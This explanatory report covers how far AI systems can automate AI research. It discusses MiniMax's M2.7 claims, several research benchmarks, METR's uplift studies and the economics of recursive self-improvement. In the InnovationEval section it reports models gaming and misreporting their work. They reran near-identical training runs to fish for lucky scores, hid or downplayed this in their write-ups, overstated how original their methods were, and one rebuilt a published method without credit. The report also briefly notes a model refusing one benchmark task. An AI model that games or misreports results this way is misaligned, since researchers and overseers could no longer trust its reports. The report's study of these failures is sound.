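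MiniMax says less about how it measured its results than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Anthropic explains what counts as a line of Claude's code and why the eightfold figure is too high. OpenAI states how many hours make an agent-workday and how often people had to step in. MiniMax gives no comparable explanation for either of its figures. The American figures also have serious weaknesses, but their definitions let readers identify them.

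MiniMax also gives no trend, although recursion depends on whether each new model is better than the last at helping build its successor. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, and changes in the mix of tasks can move the rate in the short term. Even so, a rise of that size is fairly good evidence that newer models are more useful for building the next ones. MiniMax published one range for one model, which doesn't show whether M2.7 handled more of the workflow than M2.5 did.

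No company has published an estimate of how much of a new model's improvement came from the work of earlier models. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest. Without such an estimate, it is unclear whether the rising success rates at Anthropic and OpenAI come largely from AI's contributions or mainly from more computing power and good ideas from human researchers.

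## How good are AI systems at AI research when they are tested?

By late 2026, the best AI systems could outdo human experts at choosing experiments if someone else set the problem and supplied a clear score. They did much worse at inventing new training methods. MiniMax tested M2.7 on a set of small machine learning competitions, which are at the easy end of AI research tasks, so a model could do well on them and still be poor at most AI research.

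### M2.7's medals

MiniMax tested M2.7 on the 22 competitions in MLE Bench Lite. The competitions come from Kaggle, a website where organisers post a dataset and a prediction problem, and people compete to build the most accurate model. In one, entrants must identify which of three horror writers wrote each passage. OpenAI built the full benchmark from 75 competitions, according to a survey of such tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The Lite version keeps the easiest ones, which OpenAI thought an experienced engineer could solve sensibly in under two hours, not counting the time to train the model.

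MiniMax ran M2.7 in a simple harness for three trials of 24 hours each. After each round, the agent wrote a short memory file and criticised its latest result, then used the criticism to decide what to try next. M2.7 was improving the small prediction models it had built for the competitions while its own weights stayed the same, so the test measures skill at machine learning work, not self-improvement.

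An entry wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the people in the original competition. Kaggle's thresholds depend on the number of teams, so the minimum for a bronze can be beating 90 percent of the field or only 60 percent. Among 1,000 teams, the top 100 win at least a bronze, the top 50 at least a silver and the top 12 a gold. Among 90 teams, the top 36 win at least a bronze.

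In its best run, M2.7 won medals in 15 of 22 competitions, or 68 percent, with nine golds, five silvers and a bronze. Its average over three runs was 66.6 percent, which implies about 44 medals in 66 attempts. That leaves about 29 for the other two runs, so the medal count was very consistent. MiniMax also published average rates for three rivals, and the medal counts below assume three runs for each of them.

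| Model | Average medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 47 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 66.6% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 66.6% | 44 |

M2.7 averaged about two fewer medals per run than Opus 4.6 and one fewer than GPT-5.4. With so few runs, luck could easily explain the gap to GPT-5.4. MiniMax does not say in its announcement whether the rivals ran in the same harness, and a harness built around one model may suit the others less well. Still, this was a strong result for a model that uses only about 10 billion weights at a time.

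### Why a medal says little about training a frontier model

Before a Kaggle competition opens, somebody has chosen the question, collected the data and decided how to score the answers. Entrants can try an idea, see within minutes or hours whether the score went up, and try another. Many past competitors have published their solutions, so a language model may have been trained on some of them.

A team training a frontier model has far less guidance. It has to decide which weaknesses are worth fixing, and no single score shows whether the model is better overall. A full training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so the team can't try forty versions. It has to test ideas on small models and guess which will still work on a large one. MiniMax's more efficient network design, for example, worked on small models but not on a large one.

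*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a more specific objection, that people win Kaggle-style tests mainly by preparing the data cleverly and averaging the predictions of several models. The agent uses a ready-made learning algorithm and never edits it. A better training algorithm would help with every later run, but a better entry in a contest to identify dog breeds does nothing for the next language model.

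The medals do support MiniMax's narrower claim about its reinforcement learning team. A model that can win a medal on its own two times out of three can probably run and debug many of the experiments researchers propose.

### Tests inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same narrow task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

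Anthropic warns that these are not speedups of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a program wastes 98 percent of its time, a 50-fold speedup is possible. If engineers have already tuned it until it wastes only a third, the most it can gain is a 1.5-fold speedup. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code, and it shows a very large improvement in 11 months. But every question in this task can be settled by timing the code and running automatic checks.

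Anthropic has also given Claude agents the more open-ended safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak supervisor's own, and the highest was the strong model's after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, a method that scored 70 would recover half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours, but their work was still cheap, at around $22 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

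The agents' method worked very well in the setting where they were scored but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious limitation if the purpose is to build better models. Finding such a method is useful, but a research team also needs to know which small-scale results will hold at production scale.

A later project had more success in finding methods that transfer to new settings. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it in about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.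 They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help.

A model that can be usefully trained in half an hour on one GPU is presumably small, so one 4.7 times larger may still be far from production scale. The agents also had public benchmarks that defined success, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures.

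Anthropic's remaining experiment tested judgement. The company reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and had each suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

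The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's next move 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher made a poor choice, so these figures are only useful for comparing models. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

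Together, the two figures give a rough idea of what would happen if Claude made all the decisions. If a quarter of a researcher's choices were poor and the rest strong, Claude's suggestion would be better about 31 percent of the time (0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 20). Claude would still be useful as a second opinion, particularly when a researcher is stuck, but researchers don't know at the time which of their choices are poor. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so the result depends on the judge's opinion of what they would have achieved.

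OpenAI has an internal "Recursive Self-Improvement" index, a set of tests based on real research tasks, including debugging research systems, speeding up training code, running experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the model family OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Despite its name, the index doesn't test whether a model's work makes the next model a better researcher.

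The headline of that article refers to real development work. A researcher gave Sol a short prompt, and Sol found the training settings, chose the GPUs and ran the later stages of training for Luna, the smallest model in the family. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training, so Sol had to adapt them rather than design a new recipe. He estimated that this would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

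OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

### Choosing experiments better than the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured models' judgement by running the experiments they proposed. It was meant to isolate one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them after someone else has chosen the problem.

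TasteVal has eight tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, and reports back, so that the result doesn't depend on the tested model's own coding ability. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall. The tested model sees only validation scores, and the final grade comes from a hidden test set.

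Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts then worked under the same limits as the models and through the same coding agent, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard, so a model had to beat the best of about three people on each task.

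The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours to reach their best score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finished its 40 hours with a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay. A laboratory could therefore buy 32 attempts by Opus 5.5 for the price of one by an expert, and the best of those would probably be much better than the average.

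The multiplier is not very precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks, so its score is based on seven. Working through a coding agent may have handicapped people who are used to reading their own code and logs. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this arrangement made no measurable difference to Opus 4.8, but that may not hold for people.

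They are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so the newest models are getting to good results much faster. But the best models' final scores, regardless of how long the models took to reach them, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration.

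The models were also more likely to mistake luck for progress than the researchers behind the strongest human attempts, a weakness that M2.7's hundred-round loop could have shared. Those researchers first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run.

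In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from the models, since real research rarely has a clear score. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and a weaker model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores. Still, a model that roughly matches an expert when it can check its score may well be much less useful when it has to judge for itself what counts as a good result.

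Jaffe and Sherburn then examined how original the work was. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. They also classified the experts' submissions.

| Class | What the submission did | Share of the experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Followed an existing recipe and adjusted its settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combined several known techniques in a new way | 72% |
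| Modified | Changed the structure of a known technique | 8% |
| Invented | Included a component that does not exist in the literature | 0% |

None of the 540 submissions counted as an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn also had about 1,600 individual experiments from the best runs checked, including failed ones, and found no inventions. The experts invented nothing under the same conditions either, so the results don't show that people are more creative than models. With a single GPU and 40 hours, combining known techniques was probably the sensible approach, and the better models did it more than the weaker ones.

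### Changing how a model learns

Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to test whether agents would go beyond such combinations and improve a training algorithm. They distinguish changes to how a run goes, such as training for longer or lowering the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights), from changes to how the model learns, such as rewriting the rule that determines which answers it should move towards.

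The benchmark contains ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU to improve the code, guided by a quick, rough measure of quality. The researchers then discard everything except the code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model on a test that the agent could not run. On their scale, 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the result of the original code, and 1 is a perfect score.

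The average score across 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5, the best system, averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, which means the agent either made the code worse or left nothing that worked. These scores look worse than they are because a perfect score is often unattainable. In one task, for example, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. Chi and colleagues had no human attempts for comparison, so the scores don't show that people would have done better.

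The agents were told to improve the training algorithm, but of the 263 submissions that made a classifiable change, 141 changed only how the run went. The 122 that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the others. Part of this gap exists because stronger systems were more likely to attempt such changes. Setting the models to reason for longer also raised the share that attempted them, from 8 percent at the lowest setting to 64 percent at the highest.

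A few of the successful attempts were ingenious. In one task, the original code used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve board puzzles, and the model solved 17 percent of them. Several agents instead generated many boards, marked the best move at each step, and trained the model to copy those moves. The model then solved every puzzle. This approach works only when a program can already calculate the right answer, so it would not help with a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

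In another task, agents had to find the best way to average the weights of 72 image models. One agent first rebuilt the testing software so that trying a combination took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. It could then compare many more combinations in its four hours. Chi and colleagues think this kind of preparation separated the best attempts from the rest, and they found it in very few attempts.

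Results for newer models are not much different. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published on 2 December, reports results on 45 tasks that about 60 AI researchers helped write for the company Scale AI. In each task, an agent has up to 12 hours on an H100 GPU, or the equivalent, to improve a working solution. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 13 models, closing 29.7 percent of the gap between the original solution and a theoretically perfect one. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 percent.

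The models made real progress on infrastructure and on the later stages of training, but none closed more than 6.2 percent of the gap in pretraining, which gives a model most of its abilities. This may be partly because 12 GPU-hours is very little for pretraining experiments. Yi and Gosai also blame the agents for stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, had closed 24.9 percent overall, so these scores could soon be out of date.

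### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. It tests whether a model can develop an improvement as good as one in a recent research paper it has never seen. That research paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model in training teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, and told them to develop a better method.

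On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, so comparing methods after the same number of steps gives it an unfair advantage. If one method takes twice as long per step as another, the faster one could complete 2,000 steps in the time the slower one takes to complete 1,000. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the parts of Sol's method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

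Both models overstated what they had done. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and claimed an improvement. Sol's write-up did not mention its repeat runs. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

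A laboratory would lose a lot of time to this behaviour, because a person would have to check every claimed discovery. It would be particularly damaging in an automated loop, where a false improvement could become the starting point for the next round.

Owen and Bye also tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the paper's result, so even with the right idea, the models had trouble making it work.

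An important limitation of InnovationEval is that it compares the models with a single paper. Researchers publish the projects that succeed, and there may be several failed projects for each one published. Another competent team, starting from the same point with 3,000 GPU-hours, might also have failed to find anything as good as SDPO. So the result shows that these models did not match one successful human project, but not that they are worse than the average researcher.

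### How both results can be true

A model can beat experts in TasteVal, but models found little in InnovationEval. The two tests used partly different models, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the two that attempted SDPO without having seen it. But Fable 5.1 was tested on both. In TasteVal it was about 1.7 times as efficient as the experts, although the margin of error included a tie. In InnovationEval it could not reproduce a method that it had probably read about.

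TasteVal and InnovationEval differ mainly in their starting points. TasteVal's tasks begin far below what an expert can achieve, so a model can gain a lot by choosing good settings and combining known techniques. A model that has read most of the literature and can work without a break should be very good at this. InnovationEval begins with a strong method that already contains many of those gains. To improve on it, the model has to find an idea that is not in the literature and get it working.

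The quality of the feedback also differs. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be scored quickly and with little random variation, so a higher score usually means a better solution, even if the model doesn't repeat its experiments. Small gains from a new training method are harder to tell apart from luck, so failing to repeat experiments does more harm there.

How much this matters for AI progress depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, arrive years apart, and that most advances in between come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a system with Opus 5.5's results in TasteVal could already speed up a large part of AI research. Chi and colleagues put more weight on better training algorithms, because every later model benefits from them.

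Anthropic's argument leaves out work that falls between routine fixes and breakthroughs like the transformer. SDPO is one example, and a good deal of progress comes from papers like it. InnovationEval tested models on this kind of work, and they did badly. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves warn that models' rapid improvement on TasteVal could slow if they run out of gains from tuning and combining what people have already invented.

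## How much faster does research go when AI does 30 to 50 percent of the work?

If M2.7 took over 30 to 50 percent of the hours in a research project, the project would go at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because agents take time too, people have to check their work, and a training run takes just as long whoever launches it. MiniMax's figure also comes from its description of one team's workflow, and may not be a share of hours. But even a modest speed-up could matter a great deal if it led to further ones. Whether it would depends partly on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

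### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and an agent takes on 30 hours of that work. If the agent works five times as fast as people, it finishes its part in 6 hours. The other 70 hours don't change, so the project takes 76 hours and goes 100/76, or about 1.32, times as fast.

More generally, let p be the share of the time that the agent takes over, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. The new duration, as a fraction of the old one, is (1 − p) + p/s, so

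speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits how much extra processors help. The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the agent becomes.

| | Agent handles 30% of people's work | Agent handles 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Its part takes no time | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Its part goes 5 times faster | 1.32 | 1.67 |
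| Its part takes no time, but half the project is waiting for training runs | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Its part goes 5 times faster, and half the project is waiting | 1.14 | 1.25 |

In the last two rows, people's work takes up only half of the project's time, so an agent that does 30 percent of that work speeds up only 15 percent of the project. An even split like this is realistic for reinforcement learning, where a single practice attempt can take hours.

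Waiting delays each result, but it doesn't have to limit how many projects a researcher can run. With enough chips, someone who spends half as many hours on each project can run twice as many at once. The upper rows therefore better show how many projects a researcher can run, and the lower rows better show how soon a given result arrives. The lower rows matter more to a team that needs each result before it can plan the next experiment.

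None of these numbers apply if MiniMax counted steps instead of hours. Research could then go at most 1.11 times as fast if the agent's steps used to take up a tenth of the researchers' time, and at most 5 times as fast if they used to take up four fifths.

### The cost of checking

Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As its staff began to produce much more code, human review became a bottleneck. If everyone in a team merged eight times as much code and nobody read any faster, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on review would need eight hours. Claude's automatic checks help only as far as people are willing to rely on them. Staff have also come up with more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

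The time needed to check work also limits s. If a researcher needs an hour to check work that would have taken five hours to do, that work can't go more than five times faster, even if the agent finishes it in a minute. The models that Owen and Bye tested exaggerated their results, so carefully checking a claimed discovery could take much longer than an hour.

Agents can do some of the checking themselves, but that uses computing power. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this computing use for agents that change their notes, skills or harness while the model's weights stay fixed, as in M2.7's loop. They ran six versions of an agent, one of which never changed, through the same sequences of programming and command-line tasks. They counted the tokens each version used on the tasks and, separately, on improving itself.

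Three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, propose changes, test them and decide which to keep. In every setting, all three spent more on improving the agent than on doing the tasks. Testing accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the improvement cost. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, compared with 182 million to attempt the 89 tasks.

In a much simpler method, the agent reread its recent failures after every four tasks and revised one short note to itself, without testing the revision. This matched or beat the accuracy of the three other methods and used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens on average. M2.7's loop also ran its evaluations after every change, so MiniMax may have used a lot of compute for improvements that the simpler method would have provided.

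The comparison is somewhat biased against the methods that use more tokens, because the task sequences were short and a company can use a better harness for all its later work. In one setting, Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens than the note-taking agent to do the 89 tasks, but it had used 578 million on improvement. If it kept saving tokens at the same rate after the improvement stopped, the total saved would reach 578 million after about 1,700 tasks. A large laboratory could do that many fairly quickly, although Meta-Harness also solved slightly fewer tasks in this setting.

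Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens an agent uses, and nobody has to wait while it runs. Automatic testing can therefore save people work, but it takes up chips that researchers could have used for other experiments.

### What METR has measured

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. According to a later update (METR, 2026), tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers overestimated the speedup by about 40 percentage points, so they thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

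METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first study, and their tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI than without it, a speed-up of 1.22 times. The new recruits' tasks took an estimated 4 percent less time. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. The experiment therefore missed many tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged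 people from taking part.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and distinguished between speed and value. If AI helps a researcher build a data dashboard in an hour instead of ten, the speed gain is tenfold, but the gain in value is small if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

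METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier overestimates. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys also count time saved on tasks they took up only because AI made them easy. This could have inflated the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll, despite the poll's wording.

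The latest experiment is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

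Everyone in this experiment could use AI, so it avoids the problem that spoiled the previous experiment. It measures the gain from using a better model, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But it was a pilot with a single task, and models do best on tasks that, like this one, have a clear score.

Another approach is to infer the gain from the amount of code people produce. Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change in OpenAI's public Codex repository. They estimated that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work. These are only AI models' estimates, and reproducing a known change is easier than deciding what to change.

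Kwa (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code. Kwa argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models all imply that researchers' total output has more than doubled. In one common model, output is the square root of the product of coding and all other work, so eight times as much coding gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

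Amdahl's law gives a reason for doubt. It assumes that a project is a fixed mix of tasks. If coding were half of that mix, infinitely fast coding would only double the number of finished projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that the mix has changed or the code has become wordier. One reader of Kwa's essay suggested that teams may now try out many more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before, in which case most of the extra code would add little.

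### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. METR's assessment of Anthropic put the recent pace of progress at about twice the earlier pace, so it is a different kind of evidence from METR's studies of developers.

The main public measurement in the assessment uses AECI, Anthropic's index of its models' scores on tasks with checkable answers. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. But METR had no decisive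 evidence of AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

The acceleration may also be smaller. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic's earlier progress was comparatively slow, which makes its later acceleration look larger.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be to double the pace of model improvement. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 10 points a year, with 5 from more training compute and 5 from better methods. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total to 20 points requires 15 from better methods, three times as many as before. Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

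Better methods also require experiments, which need more computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is perhaps 10 times. Cotra compares this to every researcher doing ten days of work each day, which would help more than giving each of them nine new colleagues. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff estimated gains of up to 12 times, but METR gave those answers little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long.

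The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for M2.7. Suppose it cut the time all MiniMax's researchers needed for their work by 30 to 50 percent, so that each could do 1.43 to 2 times as much. With the same computing power, methods would improve 1.20 to 1.41 times as fast (the square roots of 1.43 and 2). If better methods account for half of all progress, MiniMax's models would improve about 10 to 21 percent faster. MiniMax's figure covers only one team's workflow, so the true effect was probably smaller.

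### When a speed-up feeds on itself

A gain of 10 or 20 percent could still grow if each improvement made the next one easier. But improvements also become harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Economists describe this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, so it doubles if a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computing power.

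Now suppose that AI systems supply all the research effort and the number of chips is fixed. If the total effort so far is 100 units and the AI systems add 100 units a year, the total doubles in 12 months. If r is 1.5, efficiency has by then risen by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, so the same chips can do 2.83 times as much research. The second doubling needs twice as much effort, 200 units, and takes 12 × 2/2.83, or 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, efficiency has risen only 1.41-fold and the second doubling takes 17 months.

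| Doubling of cumulative effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the research workforce grows faster than the work needed for the next doubling, and continues but keeps slowing when r is below 1. In the last column, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, which is impossible, so r must eventually fall or some other limit must take over. Progress could still accelerate a great deal before that happened.

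The series does not apply to M2.7 because people still did much of the work. If an agent's share stays at 50 percent, improving the agent can raise the speed-up from 1.67 to at most 2, so the feedback eventually stops. The limit is 10 at a 90 percent share and 100 at 99 percent. A share that rose from one MiniMax model to the next would therefore matter much more than a share of 30 to 50 percent for a single model.

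Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could be strong enough. Once AI systems could do all AI research, better software could drive accelerating progress without more chips if r was above 1. They thought the available evidence, though limited, made that quite plausible.

### Would computing power run out?

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million AI researchers with no chips to test their ideas on would discover very little. Even if more efficient software let a laboratory run far more AI researchers, they would still have to share a fixed supply of chips for experiments.

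Under Cotra's square-root assumption, a 2.83-fold rise in AI labour multiplies useful research effort by √2.83, or 1.68, if only labour grows. With r at 1.5, the second doubling in the table would then take 12 × 2/1.68, or 14.3 months, instead of 8.5, and progress would slow down. Under this assumption, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2.

But more efficient software also lets researchers run many experiments with less computing. If a new method trains a small test model with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many tests. This helps less with ideas that researchers can test only at full scale, such as MiniMax's more efficient network design.

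Past progress is some evidence that compute is not a strict limit. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that the length of tasks AI models could complete used to grow by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, about as fast as the computing power behind them. In 2024 and 2025 task length grew faster, although spending on compute did not accelerate. Companies had found new methods, such as larger-scale reinforcement learning, that gave large gains for a fraction of the total training compute. Even so, the post's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027.

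At Anthropic, at least, progress sped up instead. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence is that none stands in the way. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to bring a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

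Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single increase in pace doesn't show that the acceleration compounds. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then raised their productivity no further, progress would speed up and later slow down as ideas became harder to find.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists, examines when feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". In its summary of the paper, METR (2026) says the acceleration could fizzle out if data, training compute, experiments or the computing power to run AI researchers became scarce, or if AI systems improved at research without improving much at anything else. METR finds none of these arguments overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.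 The most uncertain link in the feedback loop is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better methods.

Anthropic names chip production, power grids and the connections between chips as possible limits, though it doesn't expect progress to stall. Its acceleration is a weak test of whether computing power limits research, because its computing power was growing throughout. Only a laboratory that kept speeding up with few new chips could provide evidence that better software can sustain the acceleration by itself. MiniMax, which has been short of chips, is closer to that situation than Anthropic.

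## Did MiniMax's later models come faster or improve more?

MiniMax's main releases came further apart after M2.7, and the published scores don't show whether its models began to improve faster. If M2.7 had started a compounding process, later models should have arrived sooner or improved more for the same effort. The record doesn't rule out compounding, because the later models were much larger and MiniMax was short of chips. MiniMax did not mention self-evolution when it announced M3 in June. It did when it announced M4 in December, but the figure it gave can't be compared with the 30 to 50 percent it gave for M2.7.

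### Independent scores

M2.7 did better than M2.5 on tests that MiniMax did not design. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. M2.7 scored 50 on the index, 8 points more than M2.5 had about a month earlier, and ranked eighth in the world, according to VentureBeat. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which deducts points for wrong answers, M2.7 scored +1 and M2.5 scored −40.

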